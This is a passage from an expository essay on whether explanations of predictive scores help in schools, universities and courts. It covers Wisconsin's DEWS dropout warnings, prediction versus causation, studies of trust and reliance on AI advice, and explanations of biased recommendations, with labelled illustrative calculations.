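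The two findings are compatible if The Markup's comparison concerns how many eventual graduates the system had marked red. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students have these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 950 | 800 |
| Marked red | 50 | 400 |
| Average score of red students | 40 | 45 |
| Red students who graduate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Graduates who had been marked red | 40 of 950 (4%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

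The scores are more accurate for group B, missing the true rate by 15 points instead of 40. But a graduate from group B is about seven times as likely to have been labeled red. If The Markup instead meant the share of students labeled red who graduated, the findings would be harder to reconcile, because White students graduated more often at any given score.

The errors also affected the order in which students would get help. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach a White student with an 80% chance of graduating before a Black student with the same chance. Black students could be more likely to receive a needless warning and also wait longer for help when they needed it. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gaps in graduation, and they recommend correcting the scores for each group.

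A spokesperson for the department told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but was "math that reflects our systems". Unequal graduation rates would lead an accurate model to give more Black students low scores, but they do not explain why a White student should rank ahead of a Black student at equal risk. Students told The Markup that the red label itself was stigmatising and discouraging.

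In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. The state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Those students were in middle school while DEWS was still running, so the rate does not show the effect of withdrawing the scores.

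### Choosing students or choosing schools

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin had needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. They then compared the 11% of students whom each model ranked as most at risk. In the group chosen by the individual model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by the school and district model.

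They argue that this difference hardly matters when a school is deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points. Tutoring 11% of students would then raise the state's graduation rate by 0.11 × 5, or 0.55 points, whichever list the state used. With about 65,000 students in each grade, that is roughly 360 more graduates a year.

The argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for anyone who is not almost certain to graduate. Help might instead work for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time. The individual list contains more of these students, 39% against 32%, so in that case using it would help about a fifth more students graduate on time. The school-based list also misses struggling students at successful schools. However, it needs far less personal data, anyone can understand it, and it suits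 remedies such as smaller classes, which a school cannot give to one student at a time.

A student's school and district are strong predictors of dropout in Wisconsin because rich and poor families mostly live in different districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming that this pattern holds in a place like New York City.

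This is a problem for using explanations of individual scores to guide help, because all four domains that DEWS displayed describe the student. If a student is at risk largely because of the school they attend, staff who see only absences and test results may look for the cause in the student rather than the school.

### Would fewer absences have helped?

Explaining why a student is at risk may help a school choose what help to offer. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, for whom a school can choose a programme that improves attendance. Nagy and Molontay (2023), in *Interpretable Dropout Prediction*, present explanations of dropout predictions at a Hungarian university as a step towards personalised intervention.

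Suppose an eighth-grader missed 24 days of school last year. His score is 73, with a margin of 3, so DEWS labels him red. His counsellor also receives a counterfactual explanation, which DEWS did not provide, showing that with 14 absences he would have scored 77 and been labelled yellow. The explanation is faithful to the model, although another explanation method might have listed his test results first. The counsellor enrols him in an attendance programme.

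The model gives higher scores to students with 14 absences because similar students in the past graduated more often. But they may have differed from students with 24 absences in other ways. Imagine that serious trouble at home, such as a parent's illness, cuts a student's chance of graduating from 90% to 60%, and that absences themselves make no difference. Among students who miss a lot of school, 80% have trouble at home. Among those who miss little, 20% do. The graduation rates are then

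many absences: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

few absences: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%

A model that uses only absences will correctly predict an 18-point gap in graduation rates. But a programme that brought every absent student back to school would not produce any more graduates, because the trouble at home would remain. Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do". P(graduate | few absences) is 84%, the rate among students who happen to miss little school. P(graduate | do(few absences)) is the rate if someone made every student attend. If the two groups are the same size, that rate is 75%, the same as if everyone missed a lot of school.

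Absences probably do some harm, since students miss lessons. But we cannot tell from the model's predictions how much of the 18 points comes from missed lessons and how much from whatever kept students at home. If the boy is looking after his sick mother, a home carer may help him more than a call every morning. If he is avoiding bullies, making him attend could leave him worse off. In either case, better attendance would raise his score the following year. His label might then change to yellow, and he would lose his priority for help even though his prospects had not improved.

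An input can predict an outcome without causing it, and a school may be unable to change an input that does cause it. DEWS used all the inputs below for prediction. The other columns are judgements that the model's output cannot provide.

| Input | Could it affect graduation? | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absences | Probably, through missed lessons | The student, the family or the school |
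| Suspensions | Possibly, through missed lessons and conflict with staff | The school, which decides whom to suspend |
| Changes of school | Possibly, through lost friends and gaps in teaching | Mostly the family, and not always by choice |
| Low family income | Probably, through housing, health and the need to work | Government more than a school |
| Race | Only through how people and institutions treat the student | Nobody |

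The department's word "malleable" applies only to the last column. AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024), which describes a widely used alternative to DEWS, recommends flagging students only on "changeable behaviors and conditions" such as attendance and course results. This keeps students from being flagged because of their race, but a behavior or condition that can be changed still may not cause dropout.

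### Trials of early warning systems

Randomized experiments can show whether warnings improve results. The guide's system, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), gives staff readable reasons because it flags a student for crossing a stated limit, such as missing 10% of lessons. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools with 37,671 students to adopt EWIMS or carry on as usual for a year.

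| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of lessons | 10% | 14% |
| Failed a course | 21% | 26% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

The first two differences were statistically significant and are the most encouraging result for simple flags. Their cause is unclear, since most schools in the programme carried out little of it and the programme schools did not offer more or different help than the other schools. Faria and colleagues also note that nobody yet knew whether improving these indicators would improve graduation, because the research linking them was only correlational. Perdomo and colleagues report that a two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

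*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university, where counsellors received information about each student's risk. The system predicted accurately, but counselling based on it neither reduced first-year dropout nor improved students' results. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations on how to help.

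An American trial of more intensive advising, run at eleven institutions, had a better result at one of them. The programme combined risk alerts with regular reviews of students' degree plans. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised the six-year graduation rate at Georgia State University by 7% but had no significant benefit at any other institution. The Georgia State result is promising but could be due to chance, because even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly a one in four chance of a significant gain at one or more of eleven sites.

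Schechtman and colleagues then examined what the advisers at Georgia State had contributed. They paired students with nearly identical administrative records and repeatedly swapped their advice in the data. If the real advice matched students' later results better than the swapped advice did, advisers may have been acting on something that was not in the records. Five of the 20 kinds of advice passed this test, accounting for 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice given, or two thirds. That share is an upper estimate for the 20 kinds considered separately, because other things can produce the same pattern. For instance, students who already plan to return next term are more likely to ask for help with their timetable. But the advisers' notes also describe money problems, family circumstances and career plans, which an explanation of the risk score could not have contained.

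In *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025) studied a New Zealand university where a support team uses daily predictions to decide which students to contact. They matched 1,859 students who had received support with similar students who had not. Supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but there was no clear effect on how quickly they finished their degrees. Support was not assigned at random, so the students who received it may have been more motivated in ways the records did not capture. Susnjak and colleagues also cite a large randomised trial in which motivational contact kept more students enrolled among those with a predicted 31% to 40% chance of completing.

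These studies suggest that contact with a person can help, at least in the short term, but they do not isolate the effect of explaining a student's risk score. To do that, a trial would have to show every adviser the score, give a random half of them an explanation as well, and compare how the two groups' students did.

### Starting a conversation and finding mistakes

Reasons can still be useful if staff use them to start a conversation. A counsellor who sees 24 absences as well as a red label knows more than that something may be wrong. They can ask the boy why he was away and may learn about his mother, even though the explanation did not identify the cause. This works only if someone has time to talk. At Georgia State, advisers held 5,269 meetings for 520 students, about ten each over four years.

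Reasons also help people notice wrong records, such as a mistyped number of absences. The reasons DEWS gave could reveal errors in its four domains but not in its other inputs, such as a student's disability status. Students had little chance to check anything if, like those The Markup interviewed, they did not know the system existed.

Staff could also use the reasons behind a warning to question their own lists of students at risk. Clune and Knowles (2016) report in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* that DEWS flagged some students whom schools had not noticed and missed others whom schools were worried about. An explanation could help staff work out whether a flagged student was quietly struggling or had been flagged because of problems last year that had since been solved.

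Finally, an accurate list of inputs would have let schools judge the system itself. Staff in the Cudahy district first told The Markup that their counsellors were excited about DEWS. After reading The Markup's findings, including those on the system's use of race and its false alarms, the superintendent wrote that they had changed her perspective.

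## Whether explanations change trust and reliance

Institutions usually hope that explaining a system will make people trust it more. In experiments, explanations have sometimes increased students' trust, but how their grade compared with what they expected seems to matter more. For people who use a system's advice to make decisions, the main question is whether explanations help them tell good advice from bad. On average, explanations have improved these decisions very little, although they can help more when they make the advice easy to check.

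### Trust after a disappointing grade

In large online courses, students often grade one another's essays because there are too many for the staff to mark. Some students grade harshly or carelessly, so a course can correct the grades statistically. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested how much students should be told about the correction. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades, but became upset again when they saw both the original and adjusted grades.

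The experiment involved 103 learners on Coursera, an online course platform, who needed good peer grades to earn a certificate. Each learner graded their own essay and then received an adjusted peer grade, with a randomly chosen amount of information about it. Thirty-nine saw only the grade and a statement that it came from their peers. Another 34 also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for their graders' bias and accuracy. The remaining 30 read this explanation and also saw each peer's grade and how the procedure had changed it.

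Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if they received over 2 points less than they had given themselves.

| Information | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners |
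|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system less overall, but not if they had received the explanation without the individual grades. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for moderate transparency. People may accept a bad result more easily if they think the procedure was fair, and the individual grades may have drawn learners' attention back to the result. The grades may also have confused them, since learners who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who read only the explanation.

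These results are suggestive, but the six groups in the table averaged only about 17 learners each. The gap in the middle row closed partly because disappointed learners who read the explanation reported 0.70 points more trust than those who saw only a grade, and partly because the other learners who read it reported 0.48 points less. Kizilcec treats the 0.48-point difference as no real change, which is plausible, but the 0.70-point difference is not much larger. One of the four trust questions was also about understanding, so an explanation could raise the trust score without making anyone more confident in their grade.

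The disappointed learners who trusted the system least were also best equipped to challenge it, because they could see the individual grades. A learner who sees that four peers gave her essay 9 and a fifth gave it 2 has grounds for a complaint. If she were told only that a procedure had corrected for bias, she would have to trust that it had. A course that chose its explanations by how much trust they produced would therefore hide the individual grades.

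### Explaining an essay score

The grade also mattered more than the explanation when a computer marked the work. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, first asked students what they needed to know about an essay-scoring system. They then tested a general description of how the system worked and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially the difference between the expected and actual grade.

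Other experiments have found that explanations raise trust. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at a conference in April 2026, found that students reported more trust in a language model's essay scores when they learned about SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs. The researchers also measured computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could follow. Students with middling skill reported the most trust, but the effect of the disclosure did not depend on skill level. The result may differ from Conijn and colleagues' because SHAP concerns what counted towards a score, while the written explanation in their study described the system as a whole.

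Trusting a system more does not necessarily make students want it used. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students rated an automatic grader as more accurate after reading a statement about how it worked and how accurate it had been, but they were no more willing than other students to have it grade their homework or exams.

Presentation can raise trust even when the explanation contains little information. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, showed automated essay scores to 245 students at a German university. Visual elements made the scores easier to understand and therefore easier to trust, even with few details. Combining visual elements with more information about the AI risked overloading students. These findings can help people design results pages, but a company could use the same design to make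 a poor system look reliable.

Researchers would have to vary the quality of the system as well as the explanation to find out whether explanations produce justified trust. Suppose one essay-scoring program matches examiners' scores 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and that without explanations students give both a trust score of 4.0. An explanation that raised both trust scores to 4.5 would not help students tell the programs apart. One that raised trust in the better program to 4.8 and lowered it to 3.2 in the worse one would be much more useful, although average trust would still be 4.0. An unchanged average therefore does not show that an explanation failed.

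### Fewer appeals against court rulings

If explanations make people more willing to accept decisions, people may also be less likely to appeal. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

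On a seven-point scale, explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when the explanation covered the process and 4.33 when it covered the recommendation. The researchers attribute between 61% and 72% of the link between explanations and trust to participants' feeling of being treated with respect.

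A court could reasonably welcome this result, because appeals are slow and expensive, and someone who understands why she lost may avoid losing again. But if the ruling was wrong, she needs an appeal to correct it. The average intention to appeal does not separate these two effects. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the people affected would appeal without an explanation.

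| People who appeal | No explanation | Explanation that reassures everyone equally | Explanation that helps people spot mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct ruling (900 people) | 450 | 360 | 300 |
| After a wrong ruling (100 people) | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 370 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but with the reassuring one, ten more people leave a wrong ruling unchallenged, while with the other, twenty more people challenge a wrong ruling. The Dublin experiment measured a fall in intended appeals, which either kind of explanation could produce. The role of respect gives some reason to worry about the reassuring kind, because a courteous explanation can make people feel respected whether or not the ruling was sound.

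People who imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK had affected the people whose cases they handled. The same question arises in universities, where a rejected applicant who receives a kind and detailed letter may be less likely to write to the admissions office, even if someone has mistyped her test result.

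### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

An admissions officer's trust in a score matters mainly because it affects how she uses the score. To measure reliance, researchers could give officers the files of past applicants and ask whether each one went on to finish a degree. The officer answers on her own, sees a model's prediction and then answers again. If her first answer agrees with the prediction, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the model, because she may have ignored it. If her first answer and the prediction differ, exactly one of them is right, since the answer can only be yes or no.

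von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe two measures for these disagreements, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

right advice adopted = wrong answers changed after right advice / all wrong answers followed by right advice

wrong advice resisted = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An officer who always knew whether to follow the model would score 1 on both, while one who always followed it would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

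Suppose the officers disagree with the model in 200 cases, and the model is right in 100 of them. Some officers see only its predictions, while others also see explanations.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (of 100) | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong advice adopted (of 100) | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong advice resisted (of 100) | 70 | 55 |
| Correct final answers (of 200) | 130 | 130 |

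With explanations, the officers follow the model in 120 cases instead of 90, but they are right no more often, because they correct 15 more of their own mistakes and accept 15 more of the model's. An evaluator who looked only at how often the officers followed the model (the first row) would call the explanations a success, while one who looked only at how often they were right (the last row) would report no effect.

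The result also depends on how good the model is. If it is right in a share q of the disagreements, and the officers react to right and wrong advice as they did in the table, explanations change the share of correct answers by

0.15q − 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15(2q − 1)

Correct answers rise from 124 to 142 when the model is right in 160 of the 200 disagreements, but fall from 134 to 122 when it is right in only 60. The explanations are equally persuasive in both cases, so higher accuracy alone does not show that officers have become better at recognising mistakes. The effect on accuracy could also differ between groups of applicants, which matters if the model's advice is biased.

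People can misjudge advice for reasons that have little to do with explanations. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI tool to tell apart colds, influenza and dengue fever. Participants found it harder to rely on the tool appropriately when its training data contained too many dengue cases. With balanced data, they improved over time.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave, because they think about the case before seeing the advice. In practice, an officer often sees the score first, so such experiments may underestimate how much the advice influences her.

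### Following good advice that turns out to be wrong

Even the usual definition of appropriate reliance is flawed, because people can't reliably follow only the right advice unless they already know the answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should judge people by what they could have known. If a model is right in 95% of disagreements of a certain kind, an officer should follow it in all of them. She will still be wrong in 5% of them, and the usual measure will count those cases as overreliance even though she made the best available choice.

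Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance as the probability that she follows the model when the two disagree. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the model and the person each are to be right. This comparison separates the correct answers lost by following the model too often or too rarely from those lost by following it in the wrong cases.

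Take the model that was right in 160 of 200 disagreements. Suppose that 140 disagreements concern ordinary files, where the model is right 133 times, and 60 concern unusual ones, such as applicants who changed schools during their exam year, where it is right only 27 times. An ideal decision-maker follows the model on ordinary files and overrides it on unusual ones, which gives 133 + 33 = 166 correct answers. The officers' results, rounded to whole cases, are:

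| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Times the officers followed the model | 108 | 138 |
| Correct answers | 124 | 142 |
| Best possible result when following the model that often | 137 | 164 |
| Correct answers lost by following it too rarely | 29 | 2 |
| Correct answers lost by following it in the wrong cases | 13 | 22 |

The improvement came from the explanations leading the officers to follow the model about as often as they should, but the officers became worse at choosing when to follow it. The university might have achieved the same improvement by telling the officers how often the model is right. Guo and colleagues suggest this remedy for people who underestimate a model's accuracy. They suggest better incentives, clearer displays or procedures that make people think before accepting advice for those who know how accurate the model is but do not use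 the information in each case.

The example also shows how little room there may be for improvement. If the officers had followed the model every time, they would have been right in 160 cases, more than they were with or without explanations. An ideal decision-maker would have been right in only six more. Guo and colleagues note that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, yet researchers commonly find that accepting wrong advice is the main source of error. Under the usual definition, such people seem to rely on the AI both too little and too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, they found sources of error missing from the original interpretations.

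### How much explanations add to advice

The best overall estimate of the effect on decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In these experiments, people classified cases, some with help and some without. The meta-analysis measured the results in standard deviations, which show the size of an effect relative to how much people's accuracy normally varies.

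People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

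The small benefit of explanations may itself be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example by checking whether its authors had described how they assigned people to groups and whether they had excluded many participants afterwards. Experiments with more problems reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
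| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The benefit in the experiments with a low risk of bias was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). There were only four high-risk experiments, so their estimate of 0.28 is uncertain, but the pattern gives good reason to doubt the larger benefits that some researchers have reported. In the comparison with people who worked alone, the benefit was instead larger in the low-risk experiments. Haag also found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

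Counterfactual explanations had an estimated effect of −0.02, examples of similar cases 0.07 and feature attributions 0.11. The differences were not statistically significant, so a school has little reason to expect one type to lead to better decisions than another. These estimates cover only the people making decisions, and a counterfactual can still show a rejected applicant what to change.

A small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions. Results varied between experiments more than chance would explain, although most of that variation disappeared when Haag removed five unusual results. The meta-analysis also measured only accuracy, so it would show no effect if people followed more right advice and more wrong advice in equal measure, as in the invented example with 130 correct answers. Most of the explanations came from post-hoc methods, so the results are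 weaker evidence about models that people can read directly.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern as in the invented example. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from models about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

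### Explanations that make advice cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a long time, so it is tempting to accept the exit the AI suggests. If the AI draws its route, a person can check whether it crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, and explanations that were easier to use helped more. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more money by being right.

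Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they expect to gain from it. They suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations did not make checking much easier. Fok and Weld make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps someone verify the advice, and that most explanations do not help with this.

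A simplified calculation shows how this works. A person has reason to check a piece of advice if

p × d × v > c

Here p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the probability that checking would reveal the mistake, v is the value to the officer of avoiding it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time and a mistake gives her 30 minutes of extra work later. A check that always finds mistakes is worth 0.1 × 1 × 30, or 3 minutes of her time. She will not spend 20 minutes reading the whole file, but she will look at an explanation that lets her check the advice in 2 minutes. If the explanation reveals only half of the mistakes, checking is worth 1.5 minutes, so she will again accept the advice without checking it.

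In this calculation, v is the harm to the officer, but a wrong rejection harms the applicant far more. An institution may therefore need to give staff time to check decisions, or hold them responsible for mistakes, before explanations make much difference.

This account fits the evidence better than the idea that people either like or dislike explanations, and it explains why the type of explanation matters so little in Haag's results. A list of important words might help someone check whether a review is positive but not help them solve a logic puzzle. Haag prefers a broader theory, that explanations work when their form suits the task, and cites research on medical images in which explanations that took less mental effort to use led to better performance. That finding fits both theories. The meta-analysis does not show which is right because it did not compare tasks by how easily people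 could check the advice.

If the verification account is right, explanations should help most when they point to something a person can check immediately. When an essay-marking tool flags a contradiction in an argument, it can highlight the two sentences, and a teacher can read them in seconds. If its explanation is that the essay lost four points for vocabulary, she has little to check except the whole essay.

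Predictions are harder to verify. The attribution for the rejected applicant showed that she lost six points because of her school, and an officer could quickly confirm that the school's record was 40. The officer could not confirm that the applicant would fail to finish a degree, because nobody would know that for years. The explanation would help the officer find a typing error but might not improve the officer's judgement of the applicant. Dropout warnings have the same limitation, since a counsellor can check a student's absences but cannot yet know whether he will drop out.

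There is a theoretical reason to expect explanations to help only in this limited way. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because it is based on the case and the prediction, which the decision-maker already has. It could help only people who find that information difficult to use. But the ideal decision-maker also knows how reliable the model is for each kind of case. A real officer may not, and might learn something about this from an explanation, for example that the model ignores illness.

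Checking an explanation can also mislead people, because correct advice sometimes comes with faulty reasons. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 160 people in *Don't Be Fooled* (2025). When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people and the AI performed worse together. Participants also picked up incorrect reasoning from the explanations and did worse when they later did the task without help.

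An explanation that is incorrect in this sense can still be faithful to the model. A model may reach the right answer for a bad reason, and an accurate explanation would then teach people that reason. Suppose an essay deserves a high mark, and a marking tool gives it one because it is long. An experienced teacher would probably notice that length is a poor reason and might wrongly lower the mark. A new teacher might accept the reason and later reward long essays when she marks without the tool.

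## Whether explanations help people correct biased advice

On average, explanations do little to make people's decisions more accurate, but institutions also hope they will help reviewers catch a system's bias against a group. In two experiments with several hundred people each, explanations changed how often people overrode biased advice but did not make them better at recognising which advice was wrong. Some explanations narrowed the gap between women and men, while others widened it.

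### Professors and teachers

Recruitment software often has to infer people's occupations from short online biographies, and its mistakes tend to follow stereotypes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies described a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI recommendation with each biography and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

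The researchers trained two models on real biographies. One could use only 543 words linked to the two jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only 214 words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose biographies on which the models agreed, so every participant received the same advice. A third of the participants saw only the advice, a third also saw highlights of the most influential job-related words, and a third also saw highlights of the most influential gendered words.

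The advice was wrong for six of the 14 biographies, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. It was right for three female teachers, three male professors, one female professor and one male teacher. The researchers included the last two so that the advice would not seem to follow gender every time. Judging by the arithmetic, the published percentages appear to leave those two out. On the other 12 biographies, always following the advice would have given the right answer half the time.

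Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights. These differences were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), gives the figures that show what changed underneath:

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode "teacher" for a woman, advice wrong | 58.7% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
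| Overrode "teacher" for a woman, advice right | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Overrode "professor" for a man, advice wrong | 41.1% | 33.0% | 39.6% |
| Overrode "professor" for a man, advice right | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gender gap, professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap, teachers taken for professors | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |

When participants saw gendered highlights, they rejected "teacher" as the answer for a woman more often, by 4.7 points when the advice was wrong and 4.3 points when it was right. The highlights therefore barely helped them tell wrong advice from right. They also rejected "professor" 5 points more often for men who really were professors. As a result, they recognised more of the women professors and fewer of the men, and the gender gap in how often they failed to recognise a professor halved.

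Job-related highlights made the advice look reasonable, and participants accepted "professor" for a man more often, whether or not it was correct. This helped male professors but not female professors, so the gap between them grew by about 5 points. The gap for teachers hardly changed, because participants mistook more teachers of both sexes for professors. The evidence that job-related highlights widen gaps is therefore weaker than the evidence that gendered highlights narrowed one.

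The study is also an imperfect model of real reviewing. Participants were members of the public, and the researchers picked biographies that were hard to classify. Each participant saw only one kind of highlight, but a real explanation would usually mix words that look relevant with words that do not.

### Equal error rates without better judgement

Similar changes could occur in university admissions. Suppose a score is harsher on group B than on group A, although 50 of the 100 applicants in each group would finish a degree. The university considers two kinds of explanation for its admissions officers. One shows that the score uses group membership, which leads officers to admit more people from group B and fewer from group A without knowing who would finish. The other helps officers recognise the score's mistakes about individual applicants.

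| | Before | Officers shift errors | Officers recognise mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would finish but rejected | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Group B, would finish but rejected | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Group A, would not finish but admitted | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Group B, would not finish but admitted | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

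Both explanations equalise the error rates of groups A and B, but only the one that helps officers recognise mistakes increases the number of correct decisions. With the other, five capable applicants from group B gain a place and five from group A lose one.

A university could still defend the shift because it spreads mistakes evenly between the groups. But the shift works only if officers know which group the score disadvantages and by how much. If the score had treated the groups equally, with 15 errors of each kind in each group, the same shift would have led officers to reject 40% of capable applicants in group A and 20% in group B. In the biography experiment, every wrong recommendation followed a stereotype, so acting against the stereotype was bound to narrow the gap. If the model's errors had been balanced, participants might have created a gap by doing the same.

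### Fairness that people perceive

The two models in the experiment made the same recommendations, so any gap between women and men was the same size for both. Yet participants rated the model with job-related highlights 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered highlights 2.54. The questions were partly about procedure, and a participant could reasonably think it wrong to infer someone's job from the word "husband" whatever the result. But the difference in ratings did not reflect a difference in the models' gender gaps.

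Participants who gave the model the lowest fairness ratings also overrode more of its recommendations (52%) than those who gave it the highest (31%). They overrode right and wrong advice in about the same proportion whatever they thought of the model. Participants gave their ratings after finishing the task, so some may have rated the model unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

People's own biases affect what they regard as fair too. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one on credit and one on reoffending, in which people made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. Participants thought the AI was fairer, and overrode it less often, when the gap between its recommendations for women and men was closer to the gap in their own decisions. People whose own decisions favoured one gender therefore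 tended to override an even-handed AI, and could turn its fair recommendations into unfair decisions. Explanations of which inputs mattered most had no significant effect on how fair people thought the AI was.

A university that asks its admissions officers whether a score is fair may therefore learn more about the officers, or about the design of the explanation, than about the score.

### What a missing input proves

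Officers who see that a score does not use ethnicity or gender may conclude that it is fair. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that leaving out such inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results.

Checking an explanation for sensitive inputs is not enough to rule out bias, because other inputs can carry the same information, as distance from the parents' home did in the Dutch rule. Earlier research on the same collection of biographies found that models still made more errors for one gender after researchers removed pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Developers can also build misleading explanations that attribute the effect of a sensitive input to an acceptable one.

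To see why it is not necessary, suppose the invented university sets its admission test in English, and applicants who speak another language at home score 10 points lower than equally able classmates. The test counts for 30% of the overall score, so these applicants lose 3 points overall. The formula does not use home language, and its explanation looks harmless. If the university adds 3 points for these applicants, the formula treats equally able people alike, but its explanation now lists home language as an input. An officer who distrusts any formula with a sensitive input would prefer the original formula, which penalises these applicants.

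Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people became more accepting of sensitive inputs after learning that these inputs made error rates more equal. An ordinary feature attribution does not show the effect on error rates, because it explains only one person's score.

### When the bias runs through a proxy

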